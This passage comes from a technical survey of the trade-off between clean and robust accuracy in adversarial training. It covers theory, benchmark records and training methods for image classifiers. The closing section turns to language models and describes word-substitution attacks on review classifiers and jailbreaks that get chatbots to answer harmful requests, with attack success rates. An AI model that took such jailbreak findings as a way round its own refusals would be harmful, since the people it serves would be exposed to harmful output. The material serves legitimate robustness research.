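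*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues the opposite, that uncertainty about an example's true class puts a limit on provable robust accuracy. A classifier is robust at a point only if it classifies every nearby example correctly, which is harder where the classes overlap. How much this matters for photographs depends on how many of them are truly ambiguous.

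### How many examples robustness needs

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the training set may be too small to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a simple distribution in which one class has an average image θ, the other has −θ, and each example is its class's average plus random noise.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 pixels, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5. The learner flips the sign of every example from the second class, then uses the average of all its examples as the weights of a linear classifier. With one training example, clean error is below 0.01%, but almost every attack succeeds. With four examples, robust error is still about 70%, and with ten it is about 0.5%.

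The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. Their effects largely cancel on a new clean image, but an attacker can shift every pixel against the sign of its weight, even when that weight is only noise. Averaging more examples reduces the noise and leaves the attacker less to exploit.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method avoids this. They set the noise so that one example is still enough for a clean error of 1%. If the number of examples n satisfies

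n ≤ c · ε² · √d / log d

where d is the number of pixels and c is a constant, the expected robust error of any learner is close to 50%, no better than a constant guess. The proof gives the attacker the same training data as the learner. The attacker estimates the class average from those data and subtracts it from each new example of that class, after which the two classes look alike.

The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. If every pixel is either −1 or +1, as is nearly true of MNIST, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by thresholding the pixels. One training example is then enough for robustness too, although linear classifiers still need many. Adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training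 images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did.

This finite-data argument explains why robust accuracy is hard to achieve, but not why clean error rises, since the learner can always choose the accurate classifier and give up on robustness. Another finite-data argument explains the rise in clean error.

### Correct extra examples that raise clean error

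*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves that adding perturbed images with correct labels to the training set can raise clean error, even when there is no noise and a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists.

In the simplest case, a learner predicts a number by multiplying each of three inputs by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the true weights are (4, 0, 4), and the learner has one training example, (0, 0, 1), with a target of 4. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 4).

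Adding the perturbed example (1, 1, 0), whose target is also 4, requires the first two weights to sum to 4 but doesn't determine either one. The solution with the smallest sum of squares splits that total evenly, giving (2, 2, 4). The first weight is now off by 2 instead of 4, but the second, which was correct, is also off by 2. If the inputs vary independently around zero, with an average square of 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the average squared error on clean inputs rises from 16 to 4 + 40 = 44.

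In general, the extra example raises clean error when

λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the true weights and λ₁ and λ₂ the average squares of the inputs. In the example, 40 is greater than 12. The harm comes from the learner's preference for small weights, which ignores how large each input usually is. If all inputs varied equally and independently, the extra example could not raise clean error. Nor could it if the examples together determined every weight, so enough data removes the problem.

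The same trade-off appears when one fits a smooth curve to a few points on a staircase. Fitted to those points alone, the curve is nearly straight and follows the overall trend. Adding perturbed copies of the points forces the curve to be flat around each of them, and it then misses badly elsewhere. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the gap in clean error shrinks as the training set grows.

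Robust self-training gives some of this benefit without more labels. One trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on both the original and the newly labelled data. In the three-input case, the unlabelled inputs show that the second input is usually larger than the first. The learner can then fit both examples while keeping its predictions on typical inputs as close as possible to those of the ordinary model. The resulting weights are about (3.6, 0.4, 4), and the clean error is about 1.5.

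Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its clean error. In their 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, unlabelled data reduced both errors but did not eliminate the trade-off. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training with the same unlabelled images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, 4.6 points higher than PGD training.

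Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-error gap between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only once there was enough data. Both findings could hold over different ranges of training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues describe theoretical work by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, as data increases, the gap grows and then shrinks to nothing if perturbations are small. If perturbations are large enough to change the true answer, the gap persists even with infinite data.

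### A robust rule that no learner finds

The amount of data needed for robustness can grow much faster than a square root. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) proved a "No Free Robustness" theorem. For a training set of any size, they construct a family of problems in which accuracy is easy to achieve and a perfectly robust classifier exists, but learners on average do barely better than chance under attack.

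For 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction gives each input 22 large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A table assigns a random label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations of large features, and the tiny feature always has the same sign as the label.

A learner that uses only the tiny feature is 100% accurate on clean inputs, but an attacker can set that feature to zero. A classifier that contained the whole table would be 100% accurate under attack. But the training examples reveal at most 1.2% of the table, so a learner has to guess the rest. Its accuracy under attack, averaged over all possible tables, is below 51%.

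Almost all such tables have no pattern, whereas photographs of cats have much in common. So although the theorem proves that robust learning can be hopeless even when a robust classifier exists, it does not prove that robust learning is hopeless for photographs.

Prach and Lampert also proved that enough training data always produces a robust classifier if inputs are bounded and such a classifier exists. If that classifier tolerates changes of up to δ to each of d input values, 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples are enough for an average robust accuracy of 99% against changes half that size. To guarantee this accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of 8/255, the formula requires a number of examples with about 3,700 digits. This worst-case guarantee is useless in practice, but real images can need far fewer examples. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more training data reliably improved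 robust performance, and they consider the amount of data the main factor.

### Whether the classifier is too simple

A trade-off can also arise with unlimited data if the classifier is too simple. In an example from Nakkiran, each feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time. With 100,000 features, their sum favours the correct class by 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 320, so a classifier that adds them up is almost never wrong. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000.

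Nakkiran proved that for every linear classifier in this example, robust error stays above a fixed level no matter how many features there are. Using more features lowers clean error but gives the attacker more to change. A classifier that rounds each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up removes the perturbation, so the trade-off exists only among the linear classifiers.

Rounding is a simple fix, but robustness can require a much more complex classifier. In another construction, one fragile feature reveals the label, and the other features determine it only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. Any faster classifier performs close to chance under attack, however much data it is trained on. Nakkiran grants that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but notes that it only has to be too hard for the networks in use.

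It is unclear whether image networks are too simple in this sense. Mądry and colleagues' wider network lost less clean accuracy than their standard one, which fits the idea. But Yang and colleagues used PGD to train a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of perturbed ones, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% on the test set. The network was complex enough to fit most of the perturbed training images, but its training accuracy doesn't show whether it could also represent a rule that works on new images.

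### The definition of robust error

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the trade-off to the loss used in adversarial training. Suppose a blurry picture shows a cat with 70% probability, and a slightly altered version shows a cat with 90% probability. The usual loss rewards an output of 70% on both pictures if the first is the original, and 90% on both if the second is. In either case it penalizes a network that gives the true probabilities, so training produces outputs that change too little between similar pictures.

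Pang and colleagues' alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the network's output on a perturbed image with the true probabilities for that perturbed image, so a network that outputs the true probabilities has an error of zero. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so they derived bounds that justify a simpler change, replacing the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence with squared error.

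On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, this change and a limit on very small or large loss values together raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 from 81.5% to 83.8%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.6%. With PGD training, clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points. Some of the clean error was therefore avoidable with the same data and network.

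SCORE's definition of robust error changes the training loss but not the usual test. Pang and colleagues assume that no perturbation within the budget changes an input's most likely class, and under that assumption both definitions give the same error count. The assumption fails in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where an attacked input looks like a typical member of the other class. Under SCORE, the classifier's changed answer would count as correct there, even though the attack had succeeded. Pang and colleagues also accept that a trade-off can remain when training data are limited.

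### Two theoretical results from 2026

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the most accurate possible classifier with one that has the lowest possible robust error. It proves that the distance between their decision boundaries is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth enough.

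The theorem applies to two-class problems and to classifiers of any complexity. It assumes that each class has a continuous density, that data can occur everywhere, and that one class becomes more likely than the other at least at a steady rate with distance from the boundary. It also assumes that the most accurate classifier's boundary is not too irregular. The bound holds within any bounded region.

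These classes overlap at the boundary, unlike the separated classes of Yang and colleagues. Both classes are almost equally likely near the boundary, so moving it slightly should add little clean error. But the theorem bounds a distance, not clean error, and its constant depends on the data and the number of dimensions, so it gives no figure for CIFAR-10.

Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite data if both classes occur throughout a bounded region. The number of examples must then grow as ε^(−Cd), where ε is the perturbation budget, d is the number of dimensions, and C is between 1.5 and 3. With a budget of 0.1 and ten dimensions, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples, ignoring constant factors.

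*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that a trade-off can persist with unlimited data. A transformer can learn a new task from labelled examples in its input without changing its weights. Kumano studies simplified, linear transformers on tasks with two normally distributed classes that have opposite means. The means and covariance differ between tasks only by a rotation.

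Other conditions are that the perturbation is shorter than the class mean, the training loss is suitably smooth, and the transformer has at least r layers. Here r is the number of distinct variances among the directions in which the class mean has a component. When all the conditions hold, adversarial training on enough tasks, with enough examples in each, brings robust error arbitrarily close to the lowest any classifier could achieve. Ordinary training does not do this when r is at least 2, even with unlimited data.

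Clean accuracy falls because the most robust classifier differs from the most accurate one. For class mean μ and covariance Σ, the most accurate classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ and the most robust has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the allowed perturbation size. For example, features A and B from the model of Ilyas and colleagues are equally informative, but B's values are much smaller. For perturbations of length 0.2, τ is about 0.21, and the most robust classifier is right on 85% of clean inputs and just under 80% of attacked ones, compared with 92% and 50% for the most accurate classifier. No change in design or training can raise robust accuracy further.

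The two results are compatible, because Morris and colleagues describe how the difference shrinks as the budget approaches zero, while Kumano describes a loss of clean accuracy at a fixed budget. Kumano also trained more conventional six-layer transformers on two-class tasks from image datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the variation between runs. We can't determine from these experiments whether the data, the network or the training lowered clean accuracy.

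### Four claims of necessity

If the trade-off is unavoidable for a distribution, even a classifier with complete knowledge of the data would face it. Tsipras and colleagues and Kumano prove that such a trade-off exists for particular distributions with overlapping classes. For photographs at 8/255, human vision is good evidence against a large unavoidable increase in clean error, though some increase on ambiguous images remains possible. An unavoidable trade-off is more plausible at 16/255 on ImageNet, where a perturbation can sometimes change what a picture shows.

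The trade-off might instead be unavoidable only with the available data. This explanation has the best support for CIFAR-10, where PGD-trained networks do much worse on perturbed test images than on perturbed training images, and where adding unlabelled images helps considerably. However, it applies to a training set of 50,000 labelled images, and the trade-off could be avoidable with more images.

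Nakkiran proves that the trade-off is unavoidable for linear classifiers in one example, but nobody has proved this for the deep networks that researchers use on photographs. A larger network can lose less clean accuracy, but this doesn't show that the smaller one couldn't have done better, because size also affects how training proceeds.

At least part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable, because changes to training have reduced it with the same images and network design. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to TRADES. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under 10-step PGD rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 85.6% to 86.4% on clean images and from 46.6% to 49.0% under attack.

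## How far data, scale and training methods reduce the clean-error cost

On CIFAR-10, newer robust networks lose less clean accuracy than older ones, as expected if part of the loss is avoidable. On 2 April 2026, RobustBench listed the 2017 PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The leading network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard had 94.78% clean accuracy. The 2017 network therefore made about 2.5 times as many clean errors as the ordinary network, while the 2024 network made about 1.2 times as many.

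The table gives some of the records in between, in percent, at a budget of 8/255. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

| Year | WideResNet | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34-10 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 | 43.10 |
| 2019 | 28-10 | Unlabelled | 89.69 | 59.53 | 30.16 |
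| 2020 | 70-16 | Extra real images | 91.10 | 65.87 | 25.23 |
| 2021 | 70-16 | Extra real images | 92.23 | 66.56 | 25.67 |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.56 |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 | 19.97 |

Clean error and boundary error both fell by about half between 2017 and 2024, so the later networks did not become more resistant to attack by making more clean errors.

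Neither the leaderboard nor the collection that Bunzel published in July 2026 had a CIFAR-10 entry from after 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. Its network is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small patches and relates them through self-attention.

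That network makes fewer clean errors than RobustBench's ordinary one, but ordinary networks also improve with more data and better designs. In the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues, ordinary training with 500,000 unlabelled images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, and the best ordinary result in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5%. The leading network on RobustBench therefore still has a clean error rate one to six points higher than these ordinary networks, depending on which one it is compared with.

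### More data, larger networks and longer training

Carmon and colleagues set the 2019 record by adding unlabelled images to the training set, as in robust self-training. The networks that have set records since 2023 were trained with generated images instead. These images come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. The diffusion model learns from the CIFAR-10 training set itself, so RobustBench counts these networks as having no extra data.

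Some results separate the effects of data, network size and training length. Gowal and colleagues submitted networks of several sizes to RobustBench in 2020, with and without extra images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) varies the number of generated images while keeping training at 100 epochs. An epoch in such work usually means 50,000 images, the size of the original training set, however many are available. Wu and colleagues varied the size of their transformer and the length of its training.

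| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra real images for WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29 → 91.10 | 57.14 → 65.87 |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, with extra images | 89.48 → 91.10 | 62.76 → 65.87 |
| WideResNet-34-20 to 70-16, without extra images | 85.64 → 85.29 | 56.82 → 57.14 |
| 5,000 to 200,000 generated images | 86.74 → 90.61 | 55.38 → 61.32 |
| Base to large transformer, 2,000 epochs | 94.35 → 94.75 | 71.31 → 72.17 |
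| 2,000 to 10,000 epochs, large transformer | 94.75 → 95.76 | 72.17 → 74.97 |

Data had the largest effect. A larger network helped when extra images were available but made almost no difference without them, although the two size comparisons started from different networks. Longer training also helped, but only because there were enough new images.

In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, a larger supply of training images raised both clean and robust accuracy. They trained the smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images. It reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40 steps of PGD with only the real training set, compared with 94.4% and 73.6% with only generated images. The real set has 50,000 images, each of which the network saw a thousand times, while the generated set has 50 million. The gap is probably larger for transformers than for WideResNets,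 which overfit less on small datasets.

The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. On RobustBench, a 2021 WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million generated images has 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture with 20 million images from a better diffusion model and reached 92.44% and 67.31%. Other training settings may also have differed between the two models.

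With this much data, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can nearly disappear over part of its range. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight that TRADES puts on stability from 6 to 2, clean accuracy rose from 93.07% to 95.21%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 70.69% to 71.22%. In the original TRADES experiments on a ResNet-18, every reduction in this weight lowered accuracy under attack.

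### A scaling law for adversarial training

To find out how far this progress could continue, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They used seven sets of images of different quality, measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance). Their best set had an FID of 1.65, where 0 means that the generated images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones by this measure.

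They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images that the network sees. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. L is the TRADES loss, which mixes clean and attacked performance, so the formula makes no separate prediction for clean error. A straight line converts it to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

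accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The record network has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images in training. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to 0.695 and give a predicted accuracy of about 74%. Its measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. AutoAttack usually gives an accuracy about a point lower than this PGD attack does, so the prediction is close but not exact.

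Most of the predicted loss is the constant 0.561, which more parameters and more images of the same quality can't reduce. Without the other two terms, accuracy would be about 84%. Perfect images would lower the constant to 0.48 and raise this accuracy limit to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula that treats image quality differently. Its constant is 0.52, which gives a limit of about 87%.

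Approaching the ceiling would take far more computation because the exponents are so small. The formula implies that reaching 80% with the same image quality would take roughly 70 times as many parameters and 70 times as many images, or 5,000 times the computation. The record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 graphics processors current in 2024.

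The formula was more immediately useful for dividing a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. It implied that the 2023 record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to 93.11%.

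The distant predictions are less reliable than this one. The experiments used about 10²² operations in total, so the estimate for human performance extrapolates by a factor of at least 100 million. The formula also describes only WideResNets trained with one method. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and network designs, which could change the formula's constants.

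### Attacked images that people also misclassify

A ceiling below 100% might come from a flaw in the formula, or some attacked images might no longer show their original class. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the clean ones, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

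The three people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average. Assuming they would also have been right on the other 7,371 test images, which the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's 90% ceiling.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 10,000 images (7.3%) were invalid. The paper often gives this share as about 10%, but the figure near 10% is the average human error. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, as with an attacked horse that looked like a different animal.

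The attack did not cause all of the human errors. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so they must also have misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions. Those images would account for roughly three or four percentage points of the 9.5% human error. The set of 2,629 images was bound to include difficult ones, since it contains the 6.3% of test images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

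Even so, the study affects how to interpret robust error at 8/255. The standard test counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the original label, even if the attacked image now looks like something else, so a classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image could still have a robust error of several percent. Excluding the 727 invalid images would raise the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

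This correction would need new human labels for every new network, because an attack on a different network would alter different images. The labellers also saw only images on which the attack had succeeded. Some of the other 7,371 may have changed class too, with the network wrongly keeping the original label, which is the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. The exact share of invalid images is also uncertain because there were only three labellers, all from the research team.

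Invalid images may also add to clean error. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like either a dog or a horse after the ten-step attack they use in training. The image keeps the label "horse" in PGD training, so a network could learn to associate some dog-like features with horses. The paper doesn't measure how such images affect clean accuracy.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

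Robust models still lose more clean accuracy on harder datasets. Bunzel also compares robust models with ordinary networks of matching design on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and compares the ten most robust models on each dataset with the best ordinary model of any design. All figures are averages, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to a matched network | Gap of the top ten to the best ordinary model |
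|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The ImageNet budget is only half as large, so the table understates how hard that dataset is. Bunzel also took the ordinary ImageNet accuracies from an older training recipe. A better recipe exists for the same designs, so the matched gap looks smaller than it should. On CIFAR-100, only ten models had exact matches, and their average gap was 14.0 points.

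On 3 April 2026, the best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues report 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy for their large transformer. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison has 96.08% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.94% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 91.0%, helped by much more training data.

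A shortage of data probably explains part of the difference between the two CIFAR datasets. Both have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 has 500 per class while CIFAR-10 has 5,000. More of CIFAR-100's classes also look alike, which leaves less room between them for perturbations.

### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

A mixed classifier combines the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, so neither network has to be both. The simplest version takes a weighted average of their class probabilities. Suppose the robust network has a weight of 70% and the accurate one 30%. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust network assigns 55% to "dog" and 45% to "cat", but the accurate network assigns 99% to "cat". The mixture assigns 61% to "cat", which corrects the robust network's error.

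Now suppose an attack makes the accurate network give "dog" a probability of 100%, while the robust network still gives "cat" 80%. The mixture gives "cat" 56%, so the attack fails. If the robust network had given "cat" only 65%, the mixture would have given it less than 46% and been wrong, although the robust network alone would have been right. A mixture therefore works well if the robust network has high confidence when it classifies an attacked image correctly and low confidence when it misclassifies a clean one.

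MixedNUTS, a mixed classifier from 2024, combines the two networks with a nonlinear formula and needs no further training. RobustBench lists its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust. Its robust network is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images. The 2023 record network fits that description and scores 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust by itself, so mixing raises clean accuracy by about two points and lowers robust accuracy by about one. Adaptive smoothing, a related method that adds a small network to control the mixture, scores 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust.

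The trade-off is even better on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. It is 7.9 points more accurate on clean images than the best single network on that leaderboard, and 0.9 points less accurate under attack.

MixedNUTS had 70.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the standard AutoAttack and 69.71% in its developers' own test with a variant, Adaptive AutoAttack. The small difference is encouraging, and the mixture includes a network that resists attack by itself. But MeanSparse's own adaptive tests missed a weakness, so an independent attack on MixedNUTS would be stronger evidence. A mixed classifier also has to run two large networks for every image.

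### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still try to improve results using only the original 50,000 training images, partly because they consider comparisons with added data unfair. Their baselines are therefore far below the records, and a gain over a poorly trained baseline may mean little. As a yardstick, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a fast method that needs a fraction of the computation of full PGD training.

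**Robust perception.** Wang and Liu (2025) found in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* that, after adversarial training, successful attacks change a network's internal response less than failed ones. They argue that the training suppresses changes in this response too strongly, which misplaces the decision boundary. Their method encourages the response to change smoothly as the perturbation grows.

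In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget is enough to fool the network. Changing the size of the perturbation on these images during training hardly affected robustness, but a moderate perturbation gave better clean accuracy than the full one. This result fits the idea that excess margin causes some clean errors. Their method therefore attacks these images less strongly. It also blends two attacked copies of each image and trains the network so that its output for the blend matches the same blend of its outputs for the clean copies.

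**Conflict-aware updates.** Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, compute separate weight gradients for the clean and adversarial losses. If the two gradients point in similar enough directions, the method follows the clean gradient alone. Otherwise, it adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one for the sum to reach a chosen similarity to the clean gradient. For two perpendicular gradients of equal length and a target similarity of 0.8, it adds 1.33 times the clean gradient.

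**Sparse fine-tuning.** In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) start from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They identify the 5% of its main weights with the largest gradients during an initial round of adversarial training, then update only those. The main benefit is lower memory use.

The table compares each method with a baseline from the same paper, except robust perception, whose baseline comes from the robust alignment paper. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack unless marked otherwise.

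| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust perception | PreActResNet-18 | 82.09 → 82.27 | 50.72 → 50.75 |
| Robust alignment | PreActResNet-18 | 82.09 → 82.76 | 50.72 → 51.65 |
| Robust alignment | ResNet-18 | 82.92 → 83.69 | 46.74 → 47.94 |
| Robust alignment | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 → 87.54 | 50.96 → 51.76 |
| Conflict-aware updates | ResNet-18 | 82.39 → 86.59 | 39.96 → 63.01 (AutoPGD only) |
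| Sparse fine-tuning | ViT-B transformer | 85.04 → 82.55 | 41.16 → 41.61 |

Robust alignment has the most credible improvement. On PreActResNet-18, it raises both clean and robust accuracy by somewhat less than a point over ReBAT, a strong method from 2023. However, it has lower clean accuracy, though higher robust accuracy, than plain PGD training with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over the course of training. That simpler method reaches 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy in the same comparison. The gain from robust perception over ReBAT is too small to distinguish from variation between training runs.

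The conflict-aware results look too high. At 63.01% accuracy, a small network with no added data would beat a similar one on RobustBench that reaches 58.50% with 100 million generated images. For a ResNet-34, Xue and colleagues report 72.85% under AutoPGD, close to the record set by a network trained on hundreds of millions of images. Raising the attack's budget from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD only from 74.4% to 70.3%, although a budget that large should turn most correct answers into errors. The baseline also lost only about eight points, so the attack was probably too weak. The main CIFAR-10 results include no full AutoAttack test, and the baseline is weak even under AutoPGD alone.

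Sparse fine-tuning doesn't reduce the clean-error cost, and its inventors acknowledge that the trade-off remains. With the standard PGD loss, robust accuracy rises by half a point and clean accuracy falls by 2.5 points. With the TRADES loss, clean accuracy rises by 0.8 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.3. Every PGD-trained version of the transformer in these tests is less robust than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. A similar transformer that Wu and colleagues trained for much longer, with generated images, is about 30 points more accurate under attack.

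Dummy-class training once seemed to offer a much larger gain. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added a "dummy" class for each real class. Training encourages the model to put attacked cat images in the dummy cat class, and the system then converts that answer back to "cat". For a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 88.81%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

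Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explained and overturned the result in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. AutoAttack is designed to push the score for "cat" below at least one other score, and the dummy cat's score is usually the easiest to raise. The attack then appears to have succeeded, but the system still answers "cat". DAWA lowers both cat scores together, which forces the network towards a different real class. Under this attack, accuracy fell to 29.52%, about 17 points below that of the plain PGD-trained network that the dummy-class method was supposed to improve.

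## Attack success and lost usefulness in language models

The measures used for image classifiers apply directly to a text classifier if the attacker can make only a fixed set of changes. They need adjustment for a chatbot, because an attacker can write anything and refusing to answer is sometimes right.

### Word substitutions in film reviews

In an early experiment, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to judge whether a film review was positive or negative (*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*). The attacker could replace each word with one from a fixed set of up to eight similar words. The median review had about 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to test one by one.

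The training used interval bound propagation, which CROWN-IBP also uses, but with ranges for words instead of pixels. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers. If the first number is 0.2 for "best" and 0.1 and 0.5 for its two substitutes, its range is 0.1 to 0.5.

Robust training lowered a convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81% and raised its accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 75.0%. The attack success rate fell from about 91% to 7%. This resistance was real, because the network provably kept 74.2% accuracy under every permitted substitution.

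The robust network reached only 86% accuracy even on its clean training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, by contrast, a large network can fit its perturbed training images but fails on new ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might recover some of the accuracy.

They also considered treating all interchangeable words as the same word, which would have made the classifier immune to the attack. But similar words form long chains, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words would have merged into one. These included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so the classifier would have been nearly useless for judging reviews.

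### From wrong labels to harmful answers

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer one anyway. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests the model answers under attack. It usually includes requests the model would have answered without an attack, so it is closer to robust error than to the attack success rate for images.

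For example, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 12.4% of harmful requests without an attack and 44.5% under one automated attack. If the attack turned no answers into refusals, it succeeded on 37% of the requests that the model had refused without it (32.1 of 87.6 percentage points).

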